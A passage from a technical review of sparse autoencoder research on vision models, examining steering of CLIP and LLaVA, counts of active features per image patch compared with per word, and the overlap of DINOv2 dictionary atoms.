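The score also reveals a trade-off. In one comparison at the model's output, Pach and colleagues varied the number of features that could be active per image:

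| Active features | R² | Average monosemanticity score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31.3% | 0.37 |
| 10 | 60.6% | 0.19 |
| 20 | 66.8% | 0.16 |
| 50 | 74.9% | 0.07 |

Here, settings that gave better reconstructions gave less readable features. If activations were sums of a few readable concepts, we would expect some setting to do well on both. Larger dictionaries helped somewhat, but with about 20 active features, the reconstruction's R² never rose above 79% at any layer.

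### Steering CLIP, and language models that see through it

In *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025) counted how many features clearly affect CLIP's output. They trained autoencoders with 49,152 features on the layers of a smaller CLIP model, ViT-B/32. They steered the model by setting one feature to 150 on every patch, a value above which the effect stopped changing. They then measured how this changed CLIP's matches between the image and a list of 5,000 words.

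Joseph and colleagues based their steerability score on the squared changes in the words' probabilities. If a feature moves all the probability onto n words in equal shares, it scores about n × (1/n)² = 1/n. They called a feature steerable if it scored above 0.10, which corresponds to concentrating the probability on fewer than ten words. In a sample of 12,000 features from layer 11, 1,322 passed. About 100 were "perfectly" steerable, such as a "dragon" feature that moved practically all the probability to one word.

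Joseph and colleagues suggest that the other 89% of features may not matter for the output, may work only in combination with others, or may have no matching word in the list. One feature with no single consistent word promoted "sand", "desert", "beach" and "ground", which suggests a coherent concept without an exact match.

Neurons were steerable at about the same rate as features. The autoencoder's advantage was its size, which gave it many more controls. In layer 11, a quarter of the features (about 12,000) gave access to about 550 of the 5,000 words, compared with about 50 for a quarter of the neurons (192). Per unit, the neurons gave access to more than five times as many words, so this comparison doesn't show that a feature makes a better control than a neuron.

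Joseph and colleagues then used the features to remove information that misleads CLIP. In the first test, CLIP classified celebrities as male or female, and blond hair misled it. Suppressing the features for blondness raised accuracy on the worst-performing group from 77.8% to 81.1%. All the reported accuracies for this group are multiples of 1/180, so it apparently contains 180 images, and the gain is six more images classified correctly. Under a looser rule, which let accuracy on the other groups fall by up to four percentage points, accuracy on the worst-performing group reached 86.7%. Under the same rule, suppressing neurons instead raised it to 80.6%, and suppressing random features hardly helped.

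The second test used photographs of birds pasted onto backgrounds of land or water. CLIP tends to confuse the background with the type of bird. Accuracy on the worst group rose from 22.4% to 24.6%, or to 36.6% under the looser rule, both below the 50% that guessing would give.

The best results came from defending CLIP against typographic attacks, in which someone writes a word such as "tiger" on a picture of something else and CLIP classifies the picture by the word. Joseph and colleagues suppressed 495 features in the last layer, about 1% of the dictionary. Accuracy under attack rose from 66% to 72%, from 63% to 67% and from 54% to 79% on three benchmarks, while accuracy on ordinary images fell by 0.7 percentage points. The best existing defence, which adds a learned token to the text prompt, reached 73%, 66% and 83%. The autoencoder did better only on the second benchmark, but the two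 methods together reached 73%, 67% and 88%.

Steering can also improve CLIP without anyone choosing a concept to remove. *Beyond Interpretability* (2025) describes a label-free method that edits the CLS token using an autoencoder trained on the task's images. With 128 active features in the final block of ViT-L/14, the method raised accuracy on all three datasets tested. The gains were smaller than for ViT-B/16, which had more room to improve.

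Edits to CLIP can also change the text written by a model that uses it. LLaVA, a multimodal language model that takes in both images and text, gets its image tokens from CLIP. Pach and colleagues inserted an autoencoder between CLIP and the rest of LLaVA, gave LLaVA a blank white image, and asked for a short love poem. As they increased a "pencil" feature, the poem took on attributes of pencils and eventually was only about pencils. When they made a "knife" feature negative for a photograph of a cutting board, knives and strawberries, LLaVA's description stopped mentioning the knives but still included the board and the strawberries.

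In a larger test, they raised 1,000 features one at a time and had LLaVA name the content of the white image in one word each time. They used CLIP to score how well each answer matched the images that normally activate the feature, and the average score rose from 0.212 to 0.259. On the same scale, a random label scores 0.185 and the correct label scores 0.283. So the typical edit had a substantial effect, though it worked less well than the poem suggests.

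### Unfamiliar images and families of animals

If features correspond to real concepts, they might help a classifier handle images unlike its training images, because a concept such as "beak" should be useful in drawings as well as in photographs. Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models*, trained linear classifiers on ImageNet photographs, once with the final CLS token as input and once with the features of an autoencoder with eight atoms per dimension. They then tested both on other images of the same classes. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

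| Test images | DINOv2 | DINOv2 features | CLIP | CLIP features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs | 83.2 | 83.8 | 79.7 | 81.9 |
| Newly collected photographs | 75.0 | 75.5 | 70.2 | 72.5 |
| Sketches | 62.2 | 63.4 | 53.5 | 53.8 |
| Photographs selected to be difficult | 58.2 | 61.8 | 42.1 | 39.6 |
| Paintings, cartoons and other art | 75.2 | 66.3 | 57.5 | 55.8 |

These results are mixed, though Olson and colleagues describe them as striking. The features improved accuracy in five of the eight comparisons on unfamiliar images, but the largest change was a drop of almost nine points for DINOv2 on art. The features made every result worse for ResNet, an older type of network that was trained only on ImageNet. Without the sparsity penalty, accuracies were about the same as with the original activations, which suggests the gains came from sparsity and not just from giving the classifier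 more inputs. Olson and colleagues note, however, that better tuning might have improved the baseline.

A related idea is to use an autoencoder to detect unfamiliar inputs, on the assumption that it will reconstruct them badly or need more features to do so. Olson and colleagues measured reconstruction error on unfamiliar images, and Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *At the Edge of Understanding*, developed the idea further in language models. In a small GPT-2 trained only on clean text, a typo in every word increased the number of active features by nearly 30%. They combined the reconstruction error and the rarity of the active features into a single score for detecting unusual text. Their results with GPT-2 and Llama support the approach in general but don't show that it works for images.

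The clearest result from Olson and colleagues is about groups of classes. ImageNet takes its classes from WordNet, a database that arranges words in a tree, with grey whales and killer whales both under "whale". For each feature, they listed the classes that activate it and found the smallest branch of the tree that contains them all. They then calculated the feature's coverage, which is the share of classes on that branch that activate it. A feature activated by three of the four classes on a branch would have a coverage of 75%.

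Across all 40 layers of a large DINOv2 model, 479 of 491,520 features had a coverage above 99%, compared with 6 of the same number of random directions and none of the 61,440 original neurons. A feature for a single class gets 100% automatically, but layer 36 alone had 90 features that completely covered a larger group, including whales, warships, woodwind instruments, and sharks and rays. DINOv2 was trained without labels or text, so it must have learned these groupings from the images. Only about one feature in a thousand passed 99%, so the result shows that such features exist but not that they are typical of the dictionary.

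Olson and colleagues also steered Stable Diffusion, which generates images from text. Adding one feature made the people in the images elderly, and adding another turned the images into anime. But they trained the autoencoder on the part of the model that processes the text prompt, so the result is another success with language. As a preliminary observation, they also report that images and written definitions of the same thing activate overlapping features inside LLaVA.

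### Do successful edits confirm the hypothesis?

The edits are better evidence than readable features alone, because a feature could respond to blue feathers without influencing the prediction. If removing the feature changes the prediction from blue jay to nutcracker, the later parts of the system depend on that direction. But the strong linear representation hypothesis is about whole activations, and most of these experiments test one small part of them.

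Successful steering doesn't show that a model's representations are sparse. When the autoencoder's error is added back, the rest of the reconstruction cancels, so removing "blue feathers" has the same effect whether the remainder is a sum of seven other atoms, a dense mixture of hundreds, or something that isn't a sum of concepts at all. Joseph and colleagues could steer CLIP even though their L1 autoencoders needed 300 to 700 active features for a typical patch. The LLaVA experiments are a stricter test because Pach and colleagues did not add the error back. LLaVA received only what the autoencoder had captured and could still name the strawberries. The captured part must therefore contain enough to identify objects, but the experiments don't show how much else the model represents.

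Stevens and colleagues describe the features as "pseudo-orthogonal", meaning independent in practice even if not exactly perpendicular, because suppressing "sand" left the rest of the beach scene intact. This result does not establish independence, since setting the feature to zero does nothing to a patch of sea where it was already zero, whatever the angle between "sand" and "water". The unchanged labels show that the feature is confined to sand. Testing independence would require removing "sand" from a patch where another concept is also active and checking that the other concept remains, or, more simply, computing the inner products between the atoms.

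The edits also don't show that a concept has only one dimension. Joseph and colleagues had to remove 495 features to suppress written text. They chose some of these only because their atoms had an inner product above 0.2 with an atom already on the list. That threshold is several times the typical overlap between random directions in 768 dimensions. The 495 features might represent many separate concepts, such as different letters and kinds of sign, or they might be many samples from one larger structure.

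Even an edit that needs only one atom doesn't establish that the feature has its own direction. Suppose CLIP arranged colours in a ring, as some language models do with weekdays, and the autoencoder had placed an atom at blue. Subtracting that atom would move the activation from the blue point to the centre of the ring. The classifier would lose the colour and label the blue jay a nutcracker, just as it would if blue had its own direction. Distinguishing these two cases would require changing blue gradually into green and seeing which path through the activation space gives the colours in between.

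## Do image patches need more active features than words do?

Steering tests one feature at a time, so finding out whether a whole activation is sparse requires counting the features an autoencoder uses to rebuild it. Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025) compared these counts for images and text in their paper on *Prisma*, an open-source toolkit for interpreting image and video models. The toolkit includes more than 80 trained autoencoders.

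For GPT-2 Small, they cite 12 to 74 active features per token (the L0). For CLIP-B/32, which cuts an image into 49 patches of 32 by 32 pixels, they report more than 500 per patch at a comparable R². Both models use vectors of 768 numbers, so vector length can't explain the gap. They also report 122,631 active features for a single CLS token from the image encoder of the image generator Kandinsky.

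The Kandinsky figure of 122,631 active features per image is hard to believe. Gytis Daujotas (2024), in *Interpreting and Steering Features in Images*, trained the autoencoder on 1.4 million image vectors of 1,280 numbers each. It has 163,840 features, but only about 58,000 of them were ever active on his dataset, so a typical image from it can't activate 122,631. Daujotas didn't state an L0, and Joseph and colleagues may have prepared their inputs differently. Even if the count is right, using 96 coefficients for every number in the vector isn't sparse in any useful sense.

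### Dividing by the number of tokens

Joseph and colleagues suggest that the gap may come partly from how the two models cut up their input. CLIP-B/32 has about 50 tokens per image, while GPT-2 can read 1,024 tokens at once, about 20 times as many. Dividing 500 by 20 gives 25, which is well within GPT-2's range. In full, the calculation is:

500 features × 50 tokens = 25,000 active features per image

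25,000 ÷ 1,024 ≈ 24 active features per text-sized token

This normalisation treats one image as equivalent to GPT-2's full context window, roughly 750 words. Nothing in the data supports that choice. If the window were twice as long, the normalised count for CLIP would be half as large, even though CLIP and the images would be the same.

The calculation also assumes that cutting a patch into smaller ones would divide its active features among them. This might be true of some features, such as those for separate small objects. But if we cut a patch of blue sky into four, a "blue sky" feature should be active on all four pieces.

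For the Kandinsky token, the steps are:

122,631 ÷ 256 patches ≈ 479 per patch

479 × 256 ÷ 1,024 ≈ 120 per text-sized token

A CLS token is a single vector, so a "golden retriever" feature needs to be active only once there, however many patches the dog covers. Dividing by 256 instead treats the token as a stack of patches, each with its own features.

Neither normalisation supports the strong linear representation hypothesis, because the hypothesis is about individual vectors. The interference within one vector doesn't depend on how many other vectors the image has. If a patch really contains 500 active concepts in 768 dimensions, a network will have trouble reading them separately, even if the patch has good reason to contain so many.

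### Does a patch contain more than a word?

Joseph and colleagues' simplest explanation is that images are denser in information than text. Their work on steering CLIP offers some support. They found that patches near the centre of an image had a higher L0 than patches near the edge, and that this difference persisted up to the last layer. People usually put the subject of a photograph near the middle, so L0 probably rises with the amount of content. The comparison uses one autoencoder throughout, so differences in training can't explain the difference in L0. But it doesn't show how a patch compares with a word.

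They also point out that language has a fixed vocabulary with a power-law distribution, in which a few tokens are very common and most are rare. That should make early activations easy to describe. Every occurrence of "the" enters GPT-2 as the same vector, apart from its position, so one atom for "the" can account for most of that vector. Image patches have no fixed vocabulary, and two patches from different photographs are almost never identical.

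A comparison by layer fits this explanation fairly well. In *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small*, Bloom (2024) trained L1 autoencoders with about 25,000 features on GPT-2's residual stream. For CLIP-B/32, Joseph and colleagues trained TopK autoencoders with 49,152 features, exactly 64 of which are active at a time. The table compares the two sets of autoencoders at roughly the same depth.

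| Layer | GPT-2: active features | GPT-2: R² | CLIP with 64 active features: R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 98% | 83% |
| 2 | 19 | 98% | 68% |
| 5 | 44 | 95% | 69% |
| 9 | 71 | 92% | 83% |
| 11 | 59 | 93% | 78% |

In the early layers, GPT-2 gets a much better reconstruction from far fewer features. By layer 9, the two models use similar numbers of features, and GPT-2's reconstruction is better by only nine percentage points. Bloom notes that the number of active features (L0) rises with depth partly because he used the same penalty in every layer, and that penalty discourages active features less in later layers, where activation vectors are longer. But R² falls with depth even though more features are active, so the later layers seem harder to describe sparsely.

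This is the best evidence that CLIP-B/32 is less sparse than GPT-2, since CLIP does worse despite a larger dictionary. It isn't conclusive, because the CLIP autoencoders may need more training. Bloom trained on 300 million tokens, whereas one pass over ImageNet supplies only about 64 million.

The last explanation for a high count is that the CLS token might need many features because it summarises a whole image. Joseph and colleagues' own results count against this. With 64 active features, their TopK autoencoders recovered 84% to 96% of the variance of CLIP's CLS tokens, more than the autoencoders for all tokens recovered at the same depth. This is unsurprising in the early layers, where the CLS token still contains little information about the image and about 5% of the dictionary is enough for the whole dataset. But even in the last layer, where 98% of the features are in use across the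 dataset, 64 active features per token recovered 84% of the variance.

### The same vectors can give very different counts

The CLS tokens also show how much L0 depends on the autoencoder. In the last layer, an L1 autoencoder recovered 65% of the variance with 386 active features, while the TopK autoencoder recovered 84% with 64 active features. From the L1 result alone, we would overestimate the number of features this token needs by a factor of at least six.

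Joseph and colleagues suspect that training recipes designed for text may be part of the problem, and their penalty settings give a more specific reason to suspect this. For the L1 autoencoders trained only on patches, they set the penalty between 10⁻¹² and 3 × 10⁻⁷ in eleven of the twelve layers, which is too small to do much to keep features inactive. These autoencoders reached an R² of 99% with 758 to 1,008 active features, for vectors that contain only 768 numbers. With so little penalty, those counts may be far higher than the patches need. In the remaining layer, where the penalty was 10⁻⁴, 89 features were active and R² was 72%.

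A stronger penalty doesn't remove the whole gap. In layer 2, an autoencoder for all tokens with a penalty of 5 × 10⁻⁵ still used 718 active features to recover 91%, compared with 19 features to recover 98% in GPT-2.

The steering study reports results at several penalties for the output of CLIP's MLPs, the parts of each layer that process every token separately. These results show why a comparison needs more than one value of L0.

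| L1 penalty | Layer 0: L0 | Layer 0: R² | Layer 5: L0 | Layer 5: R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 57 | 89% | 368 | 77% |
| 0.00008 | 85 | 91% | 507 | 81% |
| 0.00005 | 160 | 94% | 930 | 88% |
| 0.00001 | 598 | 99% | 1,841 | 98% |

In layer 0, raising the explained variance from 89% to 99% takes about ten times as many active features. This part of CLIP looks as sparse as GPT-2 at about 90% but needs "500+" active features at 99%, so how sparse it is depends on how much variance we want the features to explain. A commenter on Daujotas's post similarly pointed out that an R² means little without an L0.

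A fair comparison therefore needs the whole curve of R² against L0 for each model, from autoencoders of the same type and relative size with similar amounts of training. If the image curve lies below the text curve everywhere, images need more features to reach any given R². If the curves cross, the answer depends on the R² chosen. Olson and colleagues found that the trade-off between reconstruction and sparsity follows the same trend in vision models as in language models, but curves with similar shapes can lie at different heights.

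Reconstructions with the same R² may preserve one model's performance better than the other's. When Bloom replaced GPT-2's last-layer activations with reconstructions that recovered 93% of the variance, the model's loss rose from 3.3 to 3.57. When Joseph and colleagues did the same with CLIP's last CLS token, recovering only 84%, the loss fell slightly, from 6.762 to 6.758. They suggest that the autoencoder removes noise. The CLIP test isn't very sensitive, because guessing evenly among 1,000 classes would give a loss of 6.908, not much worse than the original model's. Still, if the missing 16% matters little to CLIP, many of the features counted to reach a 99% target may be ones the model doesn't need.

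### Later measurements

By 2026, researchers had tested more models, and many of the counts of active features were much lower. In *Beyond Semantics*, Ro, Choi and Kim (2026) trained autoencoders with 32 features per dimension on patch tokens from late layers of twelve vision encoders. They set the average at about 30 active features per patch, but used BatchTopK, which keeps the largest coefficients across a whole batch of tokens, so a complicated patch can have more and a simple one fewer. The table gives R² and the average cosine similarity between activations and their reconstructions for six of the encoders. SigLIP2 learns from images and text, as CLIP does, and DeiT3 learns from labelled images.

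| Encoder | R² | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|
| SigLIP2-B | 97% | 0.948 |
| DINOv2-B | 96% | 0.911 |
| CLIP-B/16 | 90% | 0.923 |
| CLIP-L/14, 336-pixel images | 88% | 0.913 |
| CLIP-L/14, 224-pixel images | 82% | 0.873 |
| DeiT3-B | 78% | 0.900 |

Some of these encoders need only about 30 active features to reach the R² that GPT-2's late layers reach with 50 to 70. This is evidence against a general rule that patches need hundreds. But some of the improvement over Bloom's results probably comes from a newer type of autoencoder.

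An autoencoder can also score a high R² while reconstructing ordinary patches poorly. R² adds up squared errors, so a token ten times longer than the rest counts about a hundred times as much. In DINOv2-B, the autoencoder recovered 99.9% of the variance of the long outlier tokens, using only about seven features on each. But for a token with the average cosine similarity of 0.911, the reconstruction misses at least 17% of the squared length. DINOv2-B has a higher R² than CLIP-B/16 but a slightly lower cosine similarity, which suggests that easily reconstructed outliers account for part of its lead in R².

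The two versions of CLIP-L/14 allow a rough test of patch size. Both use 14-pixel patches, but the version for larger images divides each image into 576 patches instead of 256, so each patch covers less than half as much of the picture. With the same dictionary size and nearly the same L0, reconstruction was better on both measures in the version with 576 patches. Patch size may well matter, as Joseph and colleagues proposed, though this is only one pair of models.

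The number of active features (L0) differs between vision models, and even within DINOv2. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, used the same L1 recipe and penalty for different models and layers. In layer 6 of DINOv2, 552 active features recovered 89.5% of the variance. In layer 11, 76 recovered 95.5%, with a dictionary half the size. In layer 11 of SigLIP, the predecessor of SigLIP2, 223 recovered 90.4%. Fel and colleagues' dictionary recovers over 88% of DINOv2's variance with only eight active features per token.

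As a control, Li also generated random Gaussian vectors with the same covariance as DINOv2's layer-11 activations, so they vary by the same amounts in the same directions but have no further structure. Autoencoders trained on these vectors needed 376 active features to recover 92.6%, while 76 were enough to recover more than that from the real activations. The real activations therefore have structure that a sparse code can exploit. That structure needn't consist of independent directions, because clusters of activations could also make a sparse code efficient.

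### Why equal units are hard to find

None of these studies compares a patch and a word that contain the same amount of information, and it isn't obvious how one could. Neighbouring patches often repeat each other. *Moving Beyond Diversity* (2026) tested this redundancy in LLaVA, the multimodal language model from the steering experiments. Its method keeps only 32 image tokens, a cut of 94%, and retains about 98% of the performance on two question-answering benchmarks. Few texts would still be understandable with 94% of their words removed. However, the remaining tokens may contain information from the discarded patches, since the image encoder mixes information between tokens before LLaVA receives them.

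Applying the same autoencoder to image and text tokens inside a multimodal model could avoid the need to compare separate autoencoders. *How Visual Representations Map to Language Feature Space in Multimodal LLMs* (2025) sets up such a test with 5,000 examples, measuring sparsity and reconstruction error for both kinds of token in every layer. The dictionary and vector length are the same for both, but the amount of earlier processing differs. *Process then Retrieve* (2026) reports that image tokens already have a meaningful organisation when they enter the language model, because a vision encoder has processed them, whereas text tokens acquire theirs gradually over the layers. At the first layer, the test would therefore compare the output of an entire vision model with words that the language model has barely begun to process.

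## What did a 32,000-feature dictionary of DINOv2 show?

The dictionary that Fel and colleagues trained recovers over 88% of the variance of DINOv2's activations with about eight active features per token, which fits the linear representation hypothesis (LRH) well. But the hypothesis also requires the dictionary's atoms, the directions that represent its features, to be nearly perpendicular. Steering experiments and counts of active features can't test this. Fel and colleagues measured the angles between the atoms and found that they overlapped more than randomly chosen directions would. They also examined how the patches of a single image relate to one another and what the features respond to, and many of the features were interpretable.

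The training data were DINOv2's tokens for 1.4 million ImageNet images. The k-means algorithm sorted these tokens into 128,000 clusters of similar vectors and computed the average of each cluster. To make the dictionary more similar from one training run to the next, every atom had to be a weighted average of these cluster centres. A one-layer encoder computed the coefficients, BatchTopK kept the largest ones, and training ran for 50 passes over the data. If every pass included all the images, the autoencoder was trained on about 18 billion tokens, about 60 times as many as Bloom's autoencoders for GPT-2. Too little training is therefore unlikely to explain anything odd in this dictionary.

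### Which features do different tasks use?

Fel and colleagues chose three tasks: naming the object in an image (classification), labelling every part of the image (segmentation) and estimating how far away each part is (depth estimation). For each task, a linear model reads DINOv2's activations by computing w · a, where w is a list of learned weights. Replacing the activation a with its reconstruction gives

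w · a ≈ z₁(w · d₁) + z₂(w · d₂) + …

Each feature therefore contributes its coefficient times the alignment of its atom with the weights, and its importance is the average of this contribution over many tokens. A weak feature can rank highly if it is active on enough tokens. Suppose one feature is active on 1% of tokens, with a coefficient of 2 and an alignment of 0.5. Its importance is 0.01. A second feature with a coefficient of 0.5 and an alignment of 0.1 has an importance of 0.02 if it is active on 40% of tokens.

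For segmentation, the 50 most important features all responded to outlines, such as those of animal ears, the edges of towers and the spines of sea urchins. Fel and colleagues overstate this in their ICLR 2026 abstract when they write that segmentation relies "exclusively" on such boundary detectors. Fifty features are less than 0.2% of the dictionary, and a patch in the middle of a lawn has no outline to detect.

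For depth, they altered images in five ways and recorded how the 100 most important features changed. The alterations included blurring, warping and a filter that keeps only fine detail. Three clusters emerged:

- Features for perspective, such as converging lines, were sensitive to warping and to the fine-detail filter.
- Features for soft shadows changed mainly under a median filter, which smooths small areas.
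- Features for changes in texture or sharpness were sensitive to the median filter and to ordinary blurring.

Many features responded to more than one of these depth cues. People use the same cues to judge distance in a flat picture, and DINOv2 learned them without any depth labels.

Classification used a much larger part of the dictionary than the other two tasks. Fel and colleagues suggest this is because a classifier for 1,000 classes has many more outputs. They also found that the atoms of each task's top 100 features were more similar to each other than those of 100 random features, and were concentrated in fewer dimensions, especially for segmentation and depth. They take this as a sign that each task has its own low-dimensional region of the activation space.

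The selection alone could produce some of this similarity. Suppose 100 atoms each have an inner product of 0.4 with the same unit weight vector and are otherwise unrelated. Their inner products with each other would still average 0.4² = 0.16, because they all have a component along that vector. Random features share no such component. The effect should be strongest for tasks with few outputs, which is roughly the pattern Fel and colleagues found. A better control would be random directions selected for the same alignment with the weights.

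### Features that are active everywhere except on the object

For classification, the most important features usually included some for the object or its parts. But for a wide range of classes, the top few also included one that was active almost everywhere except on the object. Fel and colleagues call these "Elsewhere" features. In a photograph of a rabbit, the feature is active on the background but not on the rabbit. It disappears when the rabbit is removed, so it isn't a background detector.

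To find out what drives these features, the researchers hid random parts of an image and measured the feature's activation, running the model 8,000 times for each explanation. They scored each location by the feature's average activation over the runs in which that location was visible. Suppose, as an invented example, that the feature averages 3 when the rabbit's head is visible and 2 when a patch of grass is visible. The head gets the higher score, even though the feature is never active there. In the results, the object was consistently the most important region.

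This is a problem for heatmaps, the usual way to show what a feature means. A heatmap colours the patches where the feature is active, so here it would colour the grass. A reader could easily conclude, wrongly, that the classifier recognises rabbits by the grass around them and would fail on a rabbit indoors. Fel and colleagues point out in a blog post that the patches where a feature is most active need not be the ones that cause it to be active, particularly in transformers, which move information across long distances in the image. Researchers can tell the two apart by hiding parts of the image, but not by looking at activations alone.

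Spreading evidence this way could help DINOv2. The classifier reads the CLS token and the average of all the patch tokens, so the background patches still provide evidence about the rabbit when something partly covers it.

Fel and colleagues describe an Elsewhere feature as a learned negation, roughly "not the object, but the object exists". A simpler possibility is that DINOv2 spreads the information "there is a rabbit in this picture" to every patch, including those on the rabbit. On those patches, the ordinary "rabbit" feature is also active, and its atom can include this information because every patch that shows a rabbit is in a picture with a rabbit. With only about eight active features per token, the autoencoder would have little reason to use a separate one there. The Elsewhere feature would then be inactive on the rabbit because of the autoencoder, not because of DINOv2. To test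 this, one could train a classifier on background patches to detect a rabbit elsewhere in the picture, then apply it to the rabbit's own patches. If it worked there, a negation would not be needed to explain the result.

### What do the registers contain?

Fel and colleagues also measured where each feature tends to be active. They averaged its activation at each of the 261 token positions over 1.4 million images and computed the entropy of the result. A feature active at only one position has an entropy of zero, and one spread evenly over all 261 has about 8 bits. Most features were spread widely, but some were confined to one side of the image or to one kind of token.

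Hundreds of features were active only on the register tokens. They responded to properties of the whole picture, such as lighting, motion blur, artistic style, wide-angle lens distortion and the patterns light makes passing through water. This fits Darcet and colleagues' account, in which registers hold information about the whole image.

Only one feature was exclusive to the CLS token. It was active on every image and seems to do little more than mark the token as CLS. The CLS token could still contain a lot of information, because this count excludes features that the token shares with patches or registers.

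Fel and colleagues also checked whether the atoms line up with single neurons. They used the Hoyer score, which is 1 for a vector with one non-zero number and 0 for a vector whose numbers all have the same size. Random directions score about 0.20, and the atoms scored only slightly higher, so each atom involves many neurons. The LRH predicts this, but so do most competing hypotheses. The training method also makes it likely, because every atom is an average of real activations that already involve many neurons.

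### How much do the atoms overlap?

An inner product of 0.1 between two atoms could be large or small, depending on what is possible for so many atoms in so few dimensions. Fel and colleagues therefore built two other dictionaries of the same size for comparison.

The first consists of 32,000 random directions. Two random directions in 768 dimensions typically have an inner product of about 0.036, positive or negative. Among the 512 million pairs, the largest should be around 0.2.

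The other is an approximate Grassmannian frame, the arrangement that makes the largest overlap between any two directions as small as possible, much as electric charges spread out over a sphere. No formula gives this arrangement for 32,000 directions in 768 dimensions, so the researchers ran a numerical search, which took six hours on a data-centre GPU. The largest overlap was 0.066, not far above the theoretical minimum of 0.036. With eight concepts active at strength 1, that would be just low enough to tell present concepts from absent ones. In the worst case, interference would lower a present concept's reading to 0.54 and raise an absent one's to 0.53.

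The learned dictionary was further from this ideal than the random one. Most pairs of atoms overlapped only slightly, but more pairs had large overlaps than in either comparison dictionary, and some atoms formed tight clusters. The atoms were also concentrated in some dimensions and left others nearly empty.

A few pairs of features pointed in almost exactly opposite directions. Coherence uses the absolute value of the inner product, so a single such pair brings it close to 1. Under Fel and colleagues' definition, this dictionary clearly fails the low-coherence condition.

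The opposite pairs are not a serious problem, however. One pair stood for white and black shirts, and another for vertical and horizontal lines. The autoencoder's coefficients cannot be negative, so it needs two atoms to cover both ends of one axis. The two rarely interfere, because few patches show a shirt that is both white and black. Elhage and colleagues' toy networks contained such opposite pairs too. The main drawback is practical, because a search for features similar to "white shirt" would rank "black shirt" last, although both describe the colour of a shirt. Vertical and horizontal lines might be opposite points on a ring of orientations, but we cannot tell from two atoms alone whether there is a ring.

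Three features were weakly active across the entire dataset and indicated whether a token was on the left, right or at the bottom of the image. Fel and colleagues take these dense features as evidence that the representation is only partly sparse. But the formal definition only limits how many features are active on one token, so it allows a feature to be active on every token. Even if all three were, they would use only three of the eight places available on each token. They do conflict with the usual argument for superposition, which relies on most concepts being absent most of the time.

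Finally, Fel and colleagues tested whether features that are often active together have similar atoms. Co-activation and similarity were only weakly correlated (r = 0.28), so co-activation accounts for about 8% of the variation in similarity. They also found no clear groups of features that are active with each other but not with the rest of the dictionary.

### Does the overlap come from DINOv2 or from the autoencoder?

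Some of the overlap between atoms could come from how the dictionary was fitted rather than from DINOv2 itself. Fel and colleagues suggest one way this could happen. DINOv2's activations vary far more in some directions than in others, and an autoencoder that minimises squared error reduces that error most by describing the high-variance directions accurately. It therefore places more atoms there, and atoms in a smaller space overlap more. They speculate that the model's last normalisation step, which rescales each of the 768 numbers by a learned factor, may add to this by stretching the activation space.

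A two-dimensional example shows how strong the effect of stretching can be. The directions (1, 1) and (1, −1) are perpendicular. If we make the first axis three times as long, they become (3, 1) and (3, −1), and their cosine similarity is

(3 × 3 − 1 × 1) / (√10 × √10) = 0.8

Yao and colleagues pointed out that such a stretch doesn't change the coefficients. Random directions with equal variance in all 768 dimensions are therefore too strict a comparison. Random vectors with the same covariance as DINOv2's activations, like those Li used as a control, would be fairer. For instance, if the variance were concentrated in about 100 dimensions, random atoms would typically overlap by 0.1 instead of 0.036.

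The rule that atoms must be averages of cluster centres could also increase the overlap. Take three perpendicular centres u, v and w of equal length. An atom halfway between u and v has a cosine similarity of 0.5 with an atom halfway between u and w, because they share u. A dictionary made of such averages probably never resembled the random directions in Fel and colleagues' comparison. Some of the extra overlap may therefore have been there from the start, although they describe the dictionary as starting at random and becoming more coherent during training.

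Costa and Tolooshams (2026), in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, question whether overlap by itself matters at all. Two atoms can interfere only when both are active on the same token. They therefore define the effective interference between features i and j as

Iᵢⱼ = (dᵢ · dⱼ) × E[zᵢzⱼ]

where E[zᵢzⱼ] is the average product of the two coefficients over all tokens. Suppose that two atoms overlap by 0.6 but are active together on only one token in 10,000, each with a coefficient of 1. Their effective interference is 0.00006. Two atoms that overlap by just 0.05 but are active together on a tenth of all tokens have an effective interference of 0.005, about 80 times as much.

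They trained autoencoders with 16,384 features on Pythia-160M, a small language model. During training, overlap across the whole dictionary rose, while effective interference fell from its peak. Their mathematical analysis suggests why. In a simple autoencoder whose encoder and decoder share the same directions, a small training step on a token with two active features pushes those two atoms towards a right angle, but atoms that are never active together get no such push. The proof covers only two active features and very small steps, but the experiments, which used more features and ordinary training, showed the same pattern.

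These atoms started as random directions and came to overlap more, so language models can also yield dictionaries whose atoms overlap more than random directions do. The extra overlap in DINOv2's dictionary is therefore weak evidence that images are represented differently from text.

Costa and Tolooshams also found that the design of the autoencoder affects the overlap. When the encoder could learn its own directions, atoms that were often active together tended to overlap positively. This needn't cause errors. Suppose that the decoder has the atoms (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), which overlap by 0.6. An encoder that projects onto those same directions would confuse them. But an encoder with the weights (1, −0.75) and (0, 1.25) reads both without error:

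| Encoder weights | Reading for atom (1, 0) | Reading for atom (0.6, 0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| (1, −0.75) | 1 | 0 |
| (0, 1.25) | 0 | 1 |

An encoder can do this exactly for one set of active features, but it has to use the same weights for every set, so in practice it can only come close. Still, with BatchTopK, letting the encoder's directions differ from the decoder's reduced the unexplained variance from 12.4% to 8.4%. Overlapping atoms may therefore be a convenient way to reconstruct activations, whether or not the model's own concepts overlap.

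These results don't show that the overlap in DINOv2's dictionary is harmless, because Costa and Tolooshams tested language models and the raw pixels of handwritten digits, not DINOv2. The correlation of 0.28 also suggests that the overlap there isn't confined to features that are never active together. Fel and colleagues warn that a positive correlation may be automatic. The product of co-activation and inner product, summed over all pairs, equals the total squared length of the reconstructions, which cannot be negative. However, that sum includes each feature paired with itself. Without those pairs, the sum is the total effective interference, which can be zero or negative. Calculating it for the DINOv2 dictionary would show how much of the overlap has any effect.

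In a later interview about his two years of work on vision models at Harvard's Kempner Institute (Lang, 2026, *A Beautiful Puzzle*), Fel said that features are arranged "in a quasi-orthogonal fashion", called this a precise and falsifiable claim, and compared the arrangement to a Grassmannian frame. Calling the features quasi-orthogonal is defensible if it means that most pairs of atoms overlap only a little, but the comparison with a Grassmannian frame is wrong at least for DINOv2, because his paper found the dictionary to be further from such a frame than random directions are. The interview is condensed and covers a series of papers, so Fel may have been describing the hypothesis in general.

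### How are the patches of one image arranged?

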